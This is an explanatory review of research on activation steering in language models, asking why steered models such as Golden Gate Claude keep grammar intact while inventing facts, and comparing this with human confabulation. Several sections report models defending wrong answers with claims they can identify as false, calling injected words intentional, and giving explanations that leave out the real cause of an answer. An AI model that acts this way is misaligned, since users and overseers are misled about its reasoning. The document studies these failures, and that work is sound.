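At very high strengths, the simplified model puts all the probability on the tokens with the highest M. The researchers prove a different limit for a real transformer, in which the scores depend only on v and the readout matrix, and the prompt has no influence. This happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard length before each later layer and again before the final readout. When αv is much longer than everything else in the stream, rescaling leaves little apart from the direction of v.

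In the limit, if the push is the same at every position, the model gives every next token the same probabilities whatever it has just written. Always picking the most probable token would then repeat one token forever, while picking at random according to the probabilities would produce a jumble. Steered models do break down in both ways, though their text usually becomes incoherent long before this limit.

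### Tests on eleven models

The researchers tested these predictions on eleven models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters, which they trained themselves, to a version of Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards twelve concepts, including traits such as joy and evil and topics such as mathematics and medicine. They built each vector by averaging activations over 500 texts that another model had generated to show the concept. Usually, they then subtracted the average over 500 texts that the model under study had generated when given an empty prompt.

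As the strength increased from zero, most of the eight tokens that were most probable at a strength of 200 rose and then fell in probability, and a few kept rising, as the theory predicts. The top words usually matched the concept, such as "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, or "algebra" and "Pythagorean" for mathematics. Pushes at early layers fitted the theory less well and often favoured unrelated words.

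The theory was worse at predicting which tokens would become most likely. It predicts the tokens with the highest M, which was correct when the researchers pushed at the final layer but generally wrong at intermediate layers, where most steering takes place. The evidence therefore supports the shape of the curves better than the exact formula.

The test also provides little evidence about grammar. The researchers chose tokens that were probable under an extreme push, so they mostly tracked concept words. They didn't check whether verbs, articles and prepositions keep their relative probabilities, which matters most for the argument here.

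To measure the concept as a whole, they generated 32 answers to each of 12 prompts at every strength and had a language model judge whether the concept was present. Any related word counted, even in nonsensical text. Most curves were S-shaped, but some dipped in the middle. In some of these cases, the most probable token over a range of strengths was a hyphen or a full stop. This couldn't happen if M were zero for punctuation, so either the vectors carried something besides the concept or the later layers changed the push. Other dips appeared because the judge model counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil, which created a false early peak. Stricter instructions removed most of that peak.

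Cross-entropy matched the theory best. On a million tokens of web text, it rose as the push moved away from zero in either direction and levelled off at extreme strengths, as expected if the prompt no longer matters there.

### Steering as a change of prior

The multiplication formula treats a concept as a set of words. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reach nearly the same arithmetic for concepts that have no vocabulary of their own, such as a personality. They describe a model as having a belief in a concept, by which they mean a probability that the concept applies. Bayes' rule says how evidence should change such a probability. In terms of log-odds, it is an addition:

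log-odds after reading the text = log-odds before (the prior) + weight of evidence in the text

On this account, steering changes the prior, while the prompt supplies the evidence. The argument assumes that concepts are directions at right angles to one another. If the log-odds of a concept grow in proportion to how far the activations lie along its direction d, then adding αd raises them by α times the squared length of d. This increase doesn't depend on the text, so it acts like a change in the prior.

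To test this, they set a push against a varying amount of evidence. They asked an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 whether it would say certain statements, and scored how often its answer matched a persona, such as a psychopath or someone who believes that life has no meaning. Before each question, the prompt contained between 0 and 128 examples of other questions with answers that fitted the persona. The full model is

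log-odds of the persona = b + aα + γNᵏ

where b is the prior without steering, N is the number of examples, and k is less than 1 because each new example adds less than the one before. The researchers fitted the four numbers a, b, γ and k to part of the data and predicted the rest. Across five personas, the correlation between predicted and actual probabilities was 0.98. The model also predicted how many examples it would take at a given strength for the persona's answer to become the more likely one (a correlation of 0.97).

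The correlation was also high for Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and a Llama model with 70 billion parameters (between 0.97 and 0.98), and for a task in which the model had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news (0.96). It was lower (0.87) for traits the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science.

These correlations are high, but the test was less demanding than it seems. Any smooth curve that rises from near 0 to near 1 looks somewhat like an S. The strengths were as little as 0.1 apart, so many of the held-out points probably lay between points used in the fit. The curve was also fitted to average behaviour over many prompts, not to individual answers.

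The Bayesian account leads to the same conclusion as the worked example. "Bridge" starts with log-odds of −6.9 where a noun is free to vary and −16.1 where a verb has to come next. These log-odds come from the context, and the push adds the same α to both. The starting values differ because a half-finished verb phrase is overwhelming evidence against a noun, while a question about pretzels is only weak evidence against the bridge, since people sometimes mention bridges while talking about food.

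Bigelow and colleagues didn't test grammar, but one of their results is relevant. When the prompt contained many examples, the model nearly always gave the persona's answer, whether they pushed towards the persona or away from it. Strong evidence in the text outweighed pushes that had a large effect when there was little evidence.

Steering changed the log-odds almost linearly for strengths between −3 and 3 for the psychopath and two similar personas, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. At larger strengths, the model's answers drifted towards an even split between yes and no, even after a long run of examples. Neither the Bayesian formula nor the multiplication formula can produce this drift, because in both of them a stronger push towards a concept always makes it more likely. One small model, Phi-4-mini, didn't respond clearly to steering at any strength, and in the other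 models steering typically worked at only one or a few layers.

### Separating the concept from the quality of the text

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends the Bayesian account to the steering strengths where it fails. The researchers took pairs of answers to the same question, one expressing the concept and the other its opposite, such as a good and a bad restaurant review, and measured how probable each answer was under steering. The ratio of the two probabilities measures the model's preference for the concept. Their sum measures how likely the model is to give a proper answer of either kind, which the researchers call utility.

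Preference rose linearly with steering strength, as in the Bayesian model, then bent and flattened. Utility was highest near zero steering strength, stayed close to its maximum over a narrow range, then declined and levelled off. The curves had the same general shape when the researchers changed the model's weights instead of its activations.

Their explanation and the limit that Vogels and colleagues set on each push both rest on the idea that the later layers work properly only on activations in or near the normal range. A small push keeps activations close to that range, but a large one moves them out of it and degrades both the concept and the quality of the text.

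But utility is a rough measure of coherence. It falls whenever the model becomes likely to write something other than the two prepared answers, even if that is a fluent restaurant review that keeps mentioning a bridge. Part of the measured decline could therefore come from the concept intruding on the text, not from a loss of coherence. The method also assumes that preference and utility are independent, which may not hold if a concept vector carries some grammar.

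### What later layers do with a disturbance

Researchers usually push at a middle layer, and many later layers then process the result. The simplified model omits these layers. Concept vectors are never perfectly clean, so a push also adds small amounts of other things to the stream. If later layers cancelled only small disturbances, they would protect grammar from these side effects and still let the concept through.

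There is some evidence that small changes to a model's activations can leave its output almost unchanged. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gradually moved the activations after the first layer from those of one prompt to those of another. For unlike prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, and then hardly changed again. One pair was "The house at the end of the street was very", for which the model's top prediction was "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", for which it was "a".

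Because these two prompts call for different kinds of word, the flat stretches suggest that a small disturbance wouldn't change the kind of word the model expects. But this inference is weak because it rests on a few hand-picked pairs, and the researchers describe the regions as differing in meaning. They also tested 1,000 random pairs. The jumps got sharper with training and in larger models, and untrained models had none. They saw similar behaviour in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

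Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, asked whether this tolerance depends on the direction of the disturbance. There is a theoretical reason to expect that it does. Concepts in superposition interfere slightly with one another, and the network can compute reliably only if it suppresses this interference without suppressing the concepts themselves.

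The researchers gradually rotated the layer 2 activations towards a chosen direction, keeping their length the same, and recorded the angle at which activations near the end of the network changed substantially. They tested each direction in a pair, such as wealth and gender, and mixtures of the two. A mixture would cause this change at the same angle as either pure direction if the later layers responded only to the size of a disturbance, but would need a larger angle if those layers were especially sensitive to concepts.

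The exponent that summarises the result is 2 if only size matters and higher if the pure directions have an advantage. The mean exponent was 2.42 for concept directions built from differences of averages, 2.28 for features from a sparse autoencoder, and 2.03 for random directions. For differences of averages, all six models tested gave exponents above 2.

The pattern is consistent but weak. With an exponent of 2.42, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go only about 6 per cent further than a push along one of them for the same effect. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true difference is larger, because their directions only approximate the ones the model uses. In a toy network with known concepts, the exponent was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they used slightly wrong directions. They also acknowledge that the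 tolerance may have nothing to do with correcting errors. The layers might simply bring slightly unusual activations back into the normal range.

Other measurements suggest the opposite. For example, *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) reports that a change in the direction of the activations grew about 25-fold by the final layer, while a change in their length grew about 8-fold. Rescaling absorbs part of a change in length, but it doesn't protect the model against a change in direction, which is what a push mostly causes. However, both figures measure growth in absolute distance. The residual stream usually gets longer as layers add to it, so the disturbance grew less relative to the stream.

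In *Chaos in reason* (2026), small disturbances grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle of the network and shrank in the last layers. Their size at each layer was proportional to their initial size, with no sign of a threshold. A threshold could still exist for larger disturbances.

Whether later layers absorb a disturbance or amplify it seems to depend on its size, its direction and the layer where it enters. *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) suggests a more general reason why models tolerate disturbances. Every layer adds to a shared stream, so a model can compute the same thing along several parallel paths, and some paths can make up for damage to others. Tolerance in later layers plausibly also helps grammar survive, but none of this work measured grammar under a concept push, and the evidence for this explanation is much thinner than for the difference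 in starting probabilities.

Later layers also transform the push itself. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) tracked the effect of steering vectors that improve reasoning. A few layers after the push, the change in the activations was nearly at right angles to the vector that would have worked best at that layer. The push still had its effect, but through a different direction. The simplified model, in which αv reaches the readout unchanged, therefore describes a push at the last layer much better than one at a middle layer. This fits the finding that M predicts the winning tokens only at the final layer.

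### When the push carries grammar with it

Grammar survives a push towards the Golden Gate Bridge because articles and verb endings are about as common in texts about the bridge as in other texts. The formula gives grammar no special protection, so pushing with a vector built from sentences that differ in grammar does change the grammar. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) did this with tense (past, present or future) and aspect (for example "she writes" against "she is writing"). Both could be steered, tense more easily than aspect. A past-tense vector presumably has a high M for past-tense verb forms, so it acts where a bridge vector has little effect.

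Most concept vectors fall somewhere between these cases. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* that when a model has more concepts than dimensions, some concepts must overlap, so pushing one also moves others. Taimeskhanov and colleagues instead assume that each word belongs to exactly one concept, which they admit is unrealistic. Bigelow and colleagues rely on directions that barely overlap.

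Even a slight overlap with grammar matters when the push is strong. If a bridge vector gave "of" an M just 0.2 higher than "is", a push of 10 would multiply the probability of "of" relative to "is" by about 7. Grammar would then deteriorate much earlier than in the worked example, where every word except "bridge" has the same M. Such overlap could explain why a hyphen or a full stop sometimes won in the tests on real models. It also fits the finding by Xenos and colleagues that cleaner vectors lose less under steering.

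Overlap also makes the effect of a push vary from prompt to prompt. Gao and colleagues split a steering vector into a part that leads from the model's current state towards a fluent answer about the concept and a part that leads sideways. The sideways part can help or hinder, depending on which other concepts are already active. In their theory, a researcher can estimate the size of the sideways part but not whether it will help or hinder. Experiments with 100 concepts fitted this pattern. So the multiplier probably varies with context, rather than staying constant as in the simple formula, although it may be nearly constant on average.

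The accounts also don't explain whole answers. The multiplication formula predicts one token, and the persona tests required only a yes or no. In a few sample responses in *MetaSteer* (2026), including one to a question about losing weight, steering changed the wording, tone and layout, but the answers generally still did what the instruction asked. Following an instruction requires more than correct grammar, and a rule about single tokens doesn't explain how the steered model still does it.

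A rule of that kind also depends on the text already written. Once the model has written "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" starts with a probability higher than one in a thousand, because the context now favours it.

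## Why does the model invent facts and reasons to fit the concept?

Fluent text doesn't have to be false. When Golden Gate Claude described a pelican with "beautiful suspension cables", a long beak would have fitted the sentence just as well and been true. The multiplication formula explains why "cables" became a likely word, but not why pushing the concept made the description false while leaving the grammar correct.

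Research on false statements by language models suggests four possible causes. Models tend to continue in line with what they have already written, even when it is wrong. Pushing a concept may act as false evidence about the input text. It may also weaken the mechanism that produces "I don't know" answers. Finally, training may reward guessing over answering "I don't know". Several of these causes may operate at once. Most of the evidence comes from unsteered models, so it can't show how much each cause contributes when a concept is pushed.

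### Consistency with earlier words

After a model writes an odd word, it predicts the rest of the text partly from that word. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed how much this can harm the rest of an answer. They wrote three sets of 500 yes/no questions for which defending a wrong answer requires a false claim that is easy to check. In the first set, each question was whether a number was prime, and the right answer was always yes. In the second, it was whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university, and in the third, whether a list of flights connected two cities. The right answer in both of these sets was always no.

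Questions such as whether a number is prime take more steps to work out than a transformer can complete before it writes its first token. But GPT-4 began with yes or no 96 per cent of the time and ChatGPT 98 per cent. GPT-4 was right in only 17 per cent of cases and ChatGPT in 40 per cent. When the first word was wrong, the models went on to justify it. Asked whether 9,677 is prime, GPT-4 wrongly answered no and explained that it equals 13 × 745, but 13 × 745 is 9,685.

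The researchers then asked the same model about each false claim in a new conversation. GPT-4 identified 87 per cent of its own false claims as false, including a claim that 13 divides 9,677, and ChatGPT identified 67 per cent. In these cases, the models had written claims they could identify as false because the text so far made a justification the likely continuation. A steered model is similar, since Claude 3 Sonnet correctly denies having a physical form once the clamp is removed.

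Telling the models to think step by step before answering removed most of the errors. But in about 95 per cent of the answers GPT-4 still got wrong, its reasoning contained a claim that it could separately identify as false.

Newer models show the same pattern. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) split long factual answers into individual claims and checked each one. In the smallest Qwen 3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be false after a false claim as after a true one. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 1.71 times as likely. The effect remained among answers that mixed true and false claims. This check was needed because a difficult topic could produce runs of errors without any snowballing.

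Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models snowball faster is true only in relative terms. After a true claim, the chance of a false one fell from 74 per cent in the smallest model to 29 per cent in the larger. Multiplying these figures by the ratios gives the chance after a false claim, which fell from about 80 to about 50 per cent. The larger model made fewer errors in both situations, but a first error raised its chance of another by more.

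The same study helps explain why fabrications sound confident. At the first false claim in an answer, the model was uncertain, spreading its probability over many possible next tokens. This uncertainty halved within one token, while the model's disagreement with a stronger reference model took three to five tokens to halve. Once the model has written the false word, the continuation is easy to predict, and the model writes it as fluently as any other text.

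Chakrabarti also tested whether the text between one false claim and the next helps cause the second. In that text, the method lowered the probability of tokens on which the model and the reference model disagreed unusually strongly. This prevented 21 to 60 per cent of the second fabrications, depending on the model. The method uses a stronger model at every step, so part of the effect may come from that model's knowledge.

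Removing old errors from the text should also help if the text is the problem. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested this on a task in which models looked up numbers and kept a running total over many turns. Performance improved considerably when a model could see only its most recent turns, and therefore fewer of its past mistakes. Asking the model to check its own work did not fully solve the problem. According to a summary in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the effect of past errors did not depend on model size, and it disappeared when models reasoned at length before each answer.

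Longer reasoning doesn't reliably fix this, though. *TuringSpace* (2026) examined how open-weight reasoning models fail at interactive visual puzzles. Each failure came from one wrong belief, such as a misreading of the screen, that formed in the first few steps. More than four fifths of the reasoning then built on it. Models tended to invent evidence for the belief, especially when they thought for longer or had already worked out a correct alternative. An analysis of failures can't show how often models recover from a wrong start, but *PHRBench* (2026) gives some indication. It tested 18 models on reasoning problems with a false premise, and they seldom identified and corrected it, though larger models did so more often.

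Snowballing fits the pelican example well. After suggesting "Golden Gate" as a name, the model would usually explain why it suits the bird, and the name is associated with features of the bridge. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the process as association, in which a phrase such as "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely even when the resulting statement is false.

However, snowballing can't explain the first intrusive word, which has to come from the push. These experiments also don't show how much of the following text depends on that word, because the push continues while the steered model writes its reasons. A researcher could separate the effect of the word from that of the push by switching the push off immediately after the word appears. If the model still mentioned suspension cables, the text already written would be enough to produce them.

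### False evidence about the input

A push could also change what the model computes about its input. Suppose some activations normally track whether a program contains a mistake. If a researcher increases them, later layers may process a correct program as if it contained a mistake, and the model's false answer would be consistent with that error.

The Anthropic group behind Golden Gate Claude found a feature of this kind in Claude 3 Sonnet. It was active on many programming errors, including division by zero, calls with the wrong type of input, and the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages. It was not active on the same misspelling in ordinary English directions. The researchers gave the model a correct Python function for adding two numbers, followed by a call to add 1 and 2, and clamped the feature at three times its maximum activation. The model predicted an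 error message with a file name and line number instead of the answer.

The message was "unsupported operand type(s) for +: 'int' and 'int'", where "int" means a whole number. Python produces messages in this form, but not this one, because it can add whole numbers. The push made an error message likely, and the model filled in a standard template with the operator and types from the actual program, which made the message look specific.

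Clamping the feature at minus five times its maximum had the opposite effect. Given a program that did contain the misspelled variable, the model predicted the output 3, as if the program worked. This is some evidence that the feature affects how the model reads the code, because 3 is the correct sum and not a word associated with the absence of errors. A simpler explanation would be that the clamp only made error messages unlikely, leaving 3 as the next most likely continuation. In another test with the negative clamp, the researchers added a prompt for a new line of code, and the model rewrote the function without the mistake. It would have been unlikely to do that if it had read the original as correct. These single demonstrations don't settle which explanation is right.

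Pushing a concept doesn't necessarily overwrite the text. Lindsey (2026) tested this on several versions of Claude in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He paired 50 sentences with 50 unrelated words, such as "bread", and added each word's concept vector to the activations at every token of its sentence. Depending on the prompt, the model had to say what word it was thinking about or repeat the sentence.

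A second model graded the first task by picking which of ten words was closest to the answer, so chance was 10 per cent. The second task required an exact copy. Claude Opus 4.1 could do both at intermediate strengths within a certain range of layers. Every model tested scored well above chance on both tasks, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The result depended on the wording of the prompt, and the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

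The test rules out the simplest version of the false-evidence explanation, in which a push towards bread makes the model read the word "bread" in the sentence. It doesn't rule out an effect on how the model interprets the sentence. The model needs only a record of the tokens to copy the sentence, and the injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the model, long after the early layers had processed those tokens. The code example also involves a judgement about the program rather than its spelling. A steered model could therefore have an accurate record of the words in a question about pelicans while its later layers work from a distorted interpretation of the question.

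### A weakened "I don't know"

A model that lacks an answer can say so instead of inventing one. If pushing a concept interferes with this ability, the model should invent answers more often, even when the concept is unrelated to the question.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this ability in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Sparse autoencoder features separated the two groups across all four kinds of name. One feature was active on real names such as Michael Jordan and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another on invented ones such as "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

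They then steered the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown names. Turning up the "unknown" feature made the model decline nearly every question, and could also make it decline a question about a famous player. Turning up the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model declined to answer a question about a made-up player, Wilson Brown, without steering, but invented an answer when the "known" feature was turned up. Changing the model's weights so that it couldn't use the "unknown" direction reduced refusals much more. The effects were generally weaker in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1.

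The attention heads that fetch facts about a name are part of the mechanism, and they paid more attention to names the model knew. The "unknown" feature reduced that attention, even for known names, and the "known" feature increased it. The model has no specific facts to fetch about a made-up name, so trying to fetch them will probably produce a guess.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced similar mechanisms in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. In Anthropic's account, a circuit for declining to answer is on by default, and features for known entities switch it off. Hallucinations may often occur when those features do this by mistake.

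This suggests two ways that pushing the concept of a famous bridge could lead the model to invent facts, though both are speculative. A vector for a well-known landmark may carry some of the signal for "known entity" and so switch off the default. A strong push might also shrink the signal for "unknown" when the model rescales the residual stream.

The forum post *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B* describes the closest test, in which features specific to Michael Jordan were added, at twice their normal strength, to a made-up person called Michael Batkin. The probability of "basketball" rose from 3.4 to 12.5 per cent, which made it the model's top prediction, so one person's features supplied a false fact about another. But a push towards Michael Jordan would be expected to favour "basketball" in any context, so the result doesn't show that the push disabled an "I don't know"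 response. Even at 12.5 per cent, the model would usually have written something else.

A model can answer a question even when it contains information that its answer is likely to be wrong. Among questions that a small Gemma model answered, Ferrando and colleagues found a feature that distinguished right from wrong answers before the model had written them, with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another forum post, *Abstention geometry*, reports that Llama 3.1 represents whether a question has an answer separately from its tendency to decline. A push could therefore affect the tendency to decline without removing the information about whether the question has an answer.

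The model may also have a general direction for making things up, like the one Izawa and colleagues used for their persona that fabricates information. Their results don't show whether vectors for ordinary concepts overlap with this direction.

A weakened "I don't know" response could explain invented details about an obscure person, where the right response is to admit ignorance. It doesn't explain the pelican example, because the model could have produced plenty of true statements about pelicans. It also doesn't explain why Claude 3 Sonnet called itself a bridge, since the model normally gives a definite answer when asked what it is.

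### Training that rewards guessing

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI researchers, traces hallucination to the way developers train and test models. Its argument starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly, but there is no pattern from which it could work out a stranger's birthday. If the training text doesn't give the date, or gives it only once, a model that imitates the text will still produce a date in the right format.

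They make this precise by comparing two tasks, writing valid statements and telling valid statements from errors. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors. Any model that assigns probabilities to statements can also sort them, by accepting those with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. Their theorem is

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − |V|/|E| − δ

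where δ measures how far the total probability the model gives to the accepted statements is from their true total. The sorting test uses an even mix of valid statements and errors. If the model wrongly accepts an error, it gives that error a probability above 1/|E| and must therefore write it at least that often. If it wrongly rejects many valid statements, its probability has to go somewhere else, and most of the available alternatives are errors. For birthdays |V|/|E| is small, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only one right one.

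In a simplified setting, the hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once, a model should get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong after this first stage. This holds even if the training text contains no errors.

Later training can reduce the problem, but most tests of models give no credit for an honest "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right then has a better expected score than an admission of ignorance. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge:

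| Model | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% |

o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy, although it made nearly three times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple remedy on four leading models, which was to ask a question twice and decline to answer if the two answers disagreed. This reduced errors in all four but also reduced the number of right answers, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

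This theory helps explain why a push disrupts truth more easily than grammar. Training gives ungrammatical words extremely low probabilities but leaves many false statements fairly likely, so a weaker push can produce false statements. It also explains why a model fills a gap with something specific instead of leaving it empty.

Training to guess can't explain the particular errors of a steered model, because the unsteered model had the same training and doesn't give pelicans suspension cables. The shape of a pelican also isn't a fact that appears only once in the training text, so the push has to overcome knowledge that the model learned well. It most likely gets help from the text the model has already written. Training to guess is better understood as a background condition that makes invention easier when something else triggers it.

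### Reasons for a word the model did not choose

The pelican's suspension cables are part of the model's explanation for a name, but the explanation doesn't mention the push that produced the name. Lindsey ran an experiment that separates producing a word from explaining it. The experiment resembles studies of choice blindness, in which people defend choices they never made.

The researcher gives the model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind, but inserts a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's reply. In the next turn, the researcher asks whether the model meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that they did not intend it.

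Lindsey then repeated the conversation with one change, adding the concept vector for "bread" to the activations over the sentence, before the forced word appears. The model's responses now tended to describe the word as intentional and give a made-up explanation of how it had come to mind. In the "bread" example, Claude Opus 4.1 began an explanation but backed away from it as bizarre. In another example, the connection was more plausible, and the response stated it confidently.

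To measure the effect, Lindsey used 50 random pairs of sentences and forced words and counted how often the model called the word an accident. Several control conditions narrowed down the cause:

| What Lindsey injected | Where | Effect on claims of an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | The model usually called the word an accident |
| The concept matching the forced word | Over the sentence | Clearly fewer claims, within a certain range of layers |
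| A different, random concept | Over the sentence | Less of a reduction than with the matching concept |
| The matching concept | Over the later question | No similar reduction |

The random concept injection shows that the effect doesn't come from any disturbance of the activations. The injection over the later question shows that having the concept active while the model answers isn't enough to produce the effect. Lindsey also checked that the model could still copy the sentence accurately, so the injection hadn't replaced the text with something about bread.

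Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other Claude models showed some. In Opus 4.1 the most effective layer was slightly past the middle of the network. The layer about two thirds of the way through had no effect here, although it worked best in the test of distinguishing thoughts from text, so the two abilities probably rely on different mechanisms.

Lindsey takes the result as evidence that the model uses its earlier activations to decide whether it intended a word. The injection may instead have made "bread" seem a more natural response to the sentence, with the model working out from scratch what it would have said. The controls don't fully separate these explanations, because injecting a matching concept would have both effects. Lindsey describes them as two ends of a range, where the model could draw on anything from the raw text to a prepared plan for its next word.

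Either way, the experiment limits how much snowballing can explain. Without the injection, the model usually called "bread" an accident, even though the word was already in its reply. An odd word in the text was therefore not enough to make the model invent a defence, at least when the question offered an accident as an explanation. The model was much more likely to defend the word when matching activations had been injected. In ordinary steering, intrusive words generally come with such activations, because the push that produces the word also acts on earlier tokens. This is a good reason to expect a steered model to defend its intrusive words, though Lindsey tested single forced words and not long steered answers.

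### When an explanation leaves out the cause

When a steered model says it chose a name because of the colour of a pelican, it leaves out the real cause. Eftekharizadeh (2026) argues in *What Would Falsify It?* that this omission doesn't show whether the model made up the explanation from the name alone or used the real cause without naming it, because the text can look the same in both cases.

The argument rests on an experiment that introduced a known influence on models' answers. Small language models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a sentence saying that "a domain expert" had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, the sentence raised the rate of that wrong answer by 64 to 68 percentage points, from about 22 per cent. When the models explained their answers afterwards, three of the four models tested gave the expert's view as the reason in at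 most 1.8 per cent of cases, and the fourth did so in 6.4 per cent.

Eftekharizadeh then looked inside the models for signs that the explanation used the expert's suggestion anyway, using three methods: searching for the components that carried most of the effect, moving activations from the answering stage to the explaining stage, and searching for a direction that encoded which option the expert had named. All three gave promising results, but in the three main models none held up against a suitable control. The most impressive result came from changing the activations along the direction for the expert's choice, which had a large effect, much larger than changing them along a random direction with similar geometry. But a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, so most of it didn't depend on which option the expert had named.

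Another model passed the test on one measure, but the changes to its activations weren't equally large in the two conditions. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the experiments don't establish whether the explanations use the cue. A failed test covers only one way a cause could affect an explanation, and there may be others.

In a steered model, the push usually stays on while the model explains itself, so it can affect the explanation directly. That effect doesn't show whether the explanation draws on the activations that led to the original choice. Lindsey's experiment tests this more directly because the injection covered only the sentence and stopped before the model had to account for the word. The random concept, roughly like Eftekharizadeh's scrambled labels, keeps the intervention but changes its meaning. This is fairly good evidence that earlier activations affect whether a model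 says it intended a word.

The case doesn't extend to the reasons the model gives. Lindsey counted how often the model claimed an accident, but gave its invented explanations only as examples. Once a model has said it meant to write "bread", it could make up the rest from the word and the sentence, much as GPT-4 produced a factorisation to go with the word "no".

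## How far does the comparison with human confabulation hold?

People also give sincere, fluent and false accounts of themselves. Patients with amnesia do this, and so does almost anyone under the right conditions. Electrical stimulation of the brain is the closest parallel to steering, because it also disturbs a system that otherwise works. Brain damage is a looser parallel. Some stimulated patients explain what they felt or did without mentioning the current.

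### Confabulation after brain damage

In neurology, confabulation usually means that a patient with amnesia recalls things that never happened and believes them. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman who lost her memory after a brain haemorrhage. She didn't believe she was in a hospital. She thought she had several rooms there and described how she had arranged them. One morning she packed her suitcase and told a nurse she had to leave to look after her little boy, although all her children were adults.

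The researchers studied 16 patients with severe amnesia. They called a confabulation spontaneous if the patient ever acted on it, as this woman did. They measured provoked confabulation by counting the false words each patient produced when recalling a list. Healthy people produce about one. The woman with the suitcase produced none, while another patient, who knew where she was and never confabulated in conversation, produced 37. Since each type can occur without the other, the researchers concluded that they are separate disorders rather than mild and severe forms of the same one.

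*Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) distinguished four types in 29 patients: false words in memory tests, confabulations that patients act on, momentary confabulations, which are false answers in conversation, and fantastic ones, which make no sense in the real world. One man said that armed soldiers had landed in his garden by helicopter to kill him because he was a spy. Golden Gate Claude's answers resemble momentary confabulations in that each responds to a question, but its claim to be a bridge is closer to the fantastic type.

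An old theory is that patients invent memories to fill embarrassing gaps. Schnider and colleagues tested it with 15 questions about things that don't exist, such as "Who is Princess Lolita?" Healthy people answered 0.8 of them on average, spontaneous confabulators 3.2 and the other patients 1.1. The differences weren't statistically significant, but only five spontaneous confabulators took the test, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Nahum and colleagues later found a link between gap-filling and momentary confabulation. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* cites several studies as evidence against the theory. Patients in those studies didn't confabulate when "I don't know" was the normal answer, for example when asked what they had done on 13 March 1985.

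Other theories attribute confabulation to faulty checking. One is that patients lose track of where a memory came from and mistake something they imagined or heard about for something they experienced. The evidence for this is weak. Nahum and colleagues cite a comparison in which a confabulating patient did no worse on tests of source memory than patients who didn't confabulate. A second theory, strategic retrieval, has more support. On this theory, a memory search brings up the wrong item and the check that should reject it fails. This would explain why confabulating patients also get details wrong in fairy tales and Bible stories, which aren't memories of their own lives.

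Schnider's theory concerns a filter for memories that have nothing to do with the present. In the 1996 study, patients looked at a long series of pictures and said whether each one had already appeared in that series. An hour later they did the same with a second series, in which the repeated pictures from the first series appeared only once and others repeated instead. Familiarity was now misleading, because a picture could be familiar from the first series alone. The researchers calculated

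filter failure = (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 2) − (false alarms ÷ correct detections in run 1)

Every spontaneous confabulator they tested scored higher than every other patient and every healthy participant. The score didn't predict provoked confabulation.

In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) places the filter in the rear part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the underside of the frontal lobes. In healthy people, brain activity that reflects the filter appears 200 to 300 milliseconds after they see a picture, while activity linked to recognition appears at 400 to 600. The brain therefore seems to rule out an irrelevant memory before the person has recognised it. The filter can also fail without brain damage. Healthy volunteers made more false alarms on a difficult version of the task after taking L-dopa, which the brain converts to dopamine, than after taking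 a drug that blocks dopamine.

Of the theories of human confabulation, this one seems closest to Golden Gate Claude, which treated a bridge as relevant to everything, but the cause may be different. In Schnider's patients, ordinary memories get through because the filter has failed, whereas steering makes a concept abnormally strong, so it might get past even a working filter. Nobody has shown that a transformer has such a filter.

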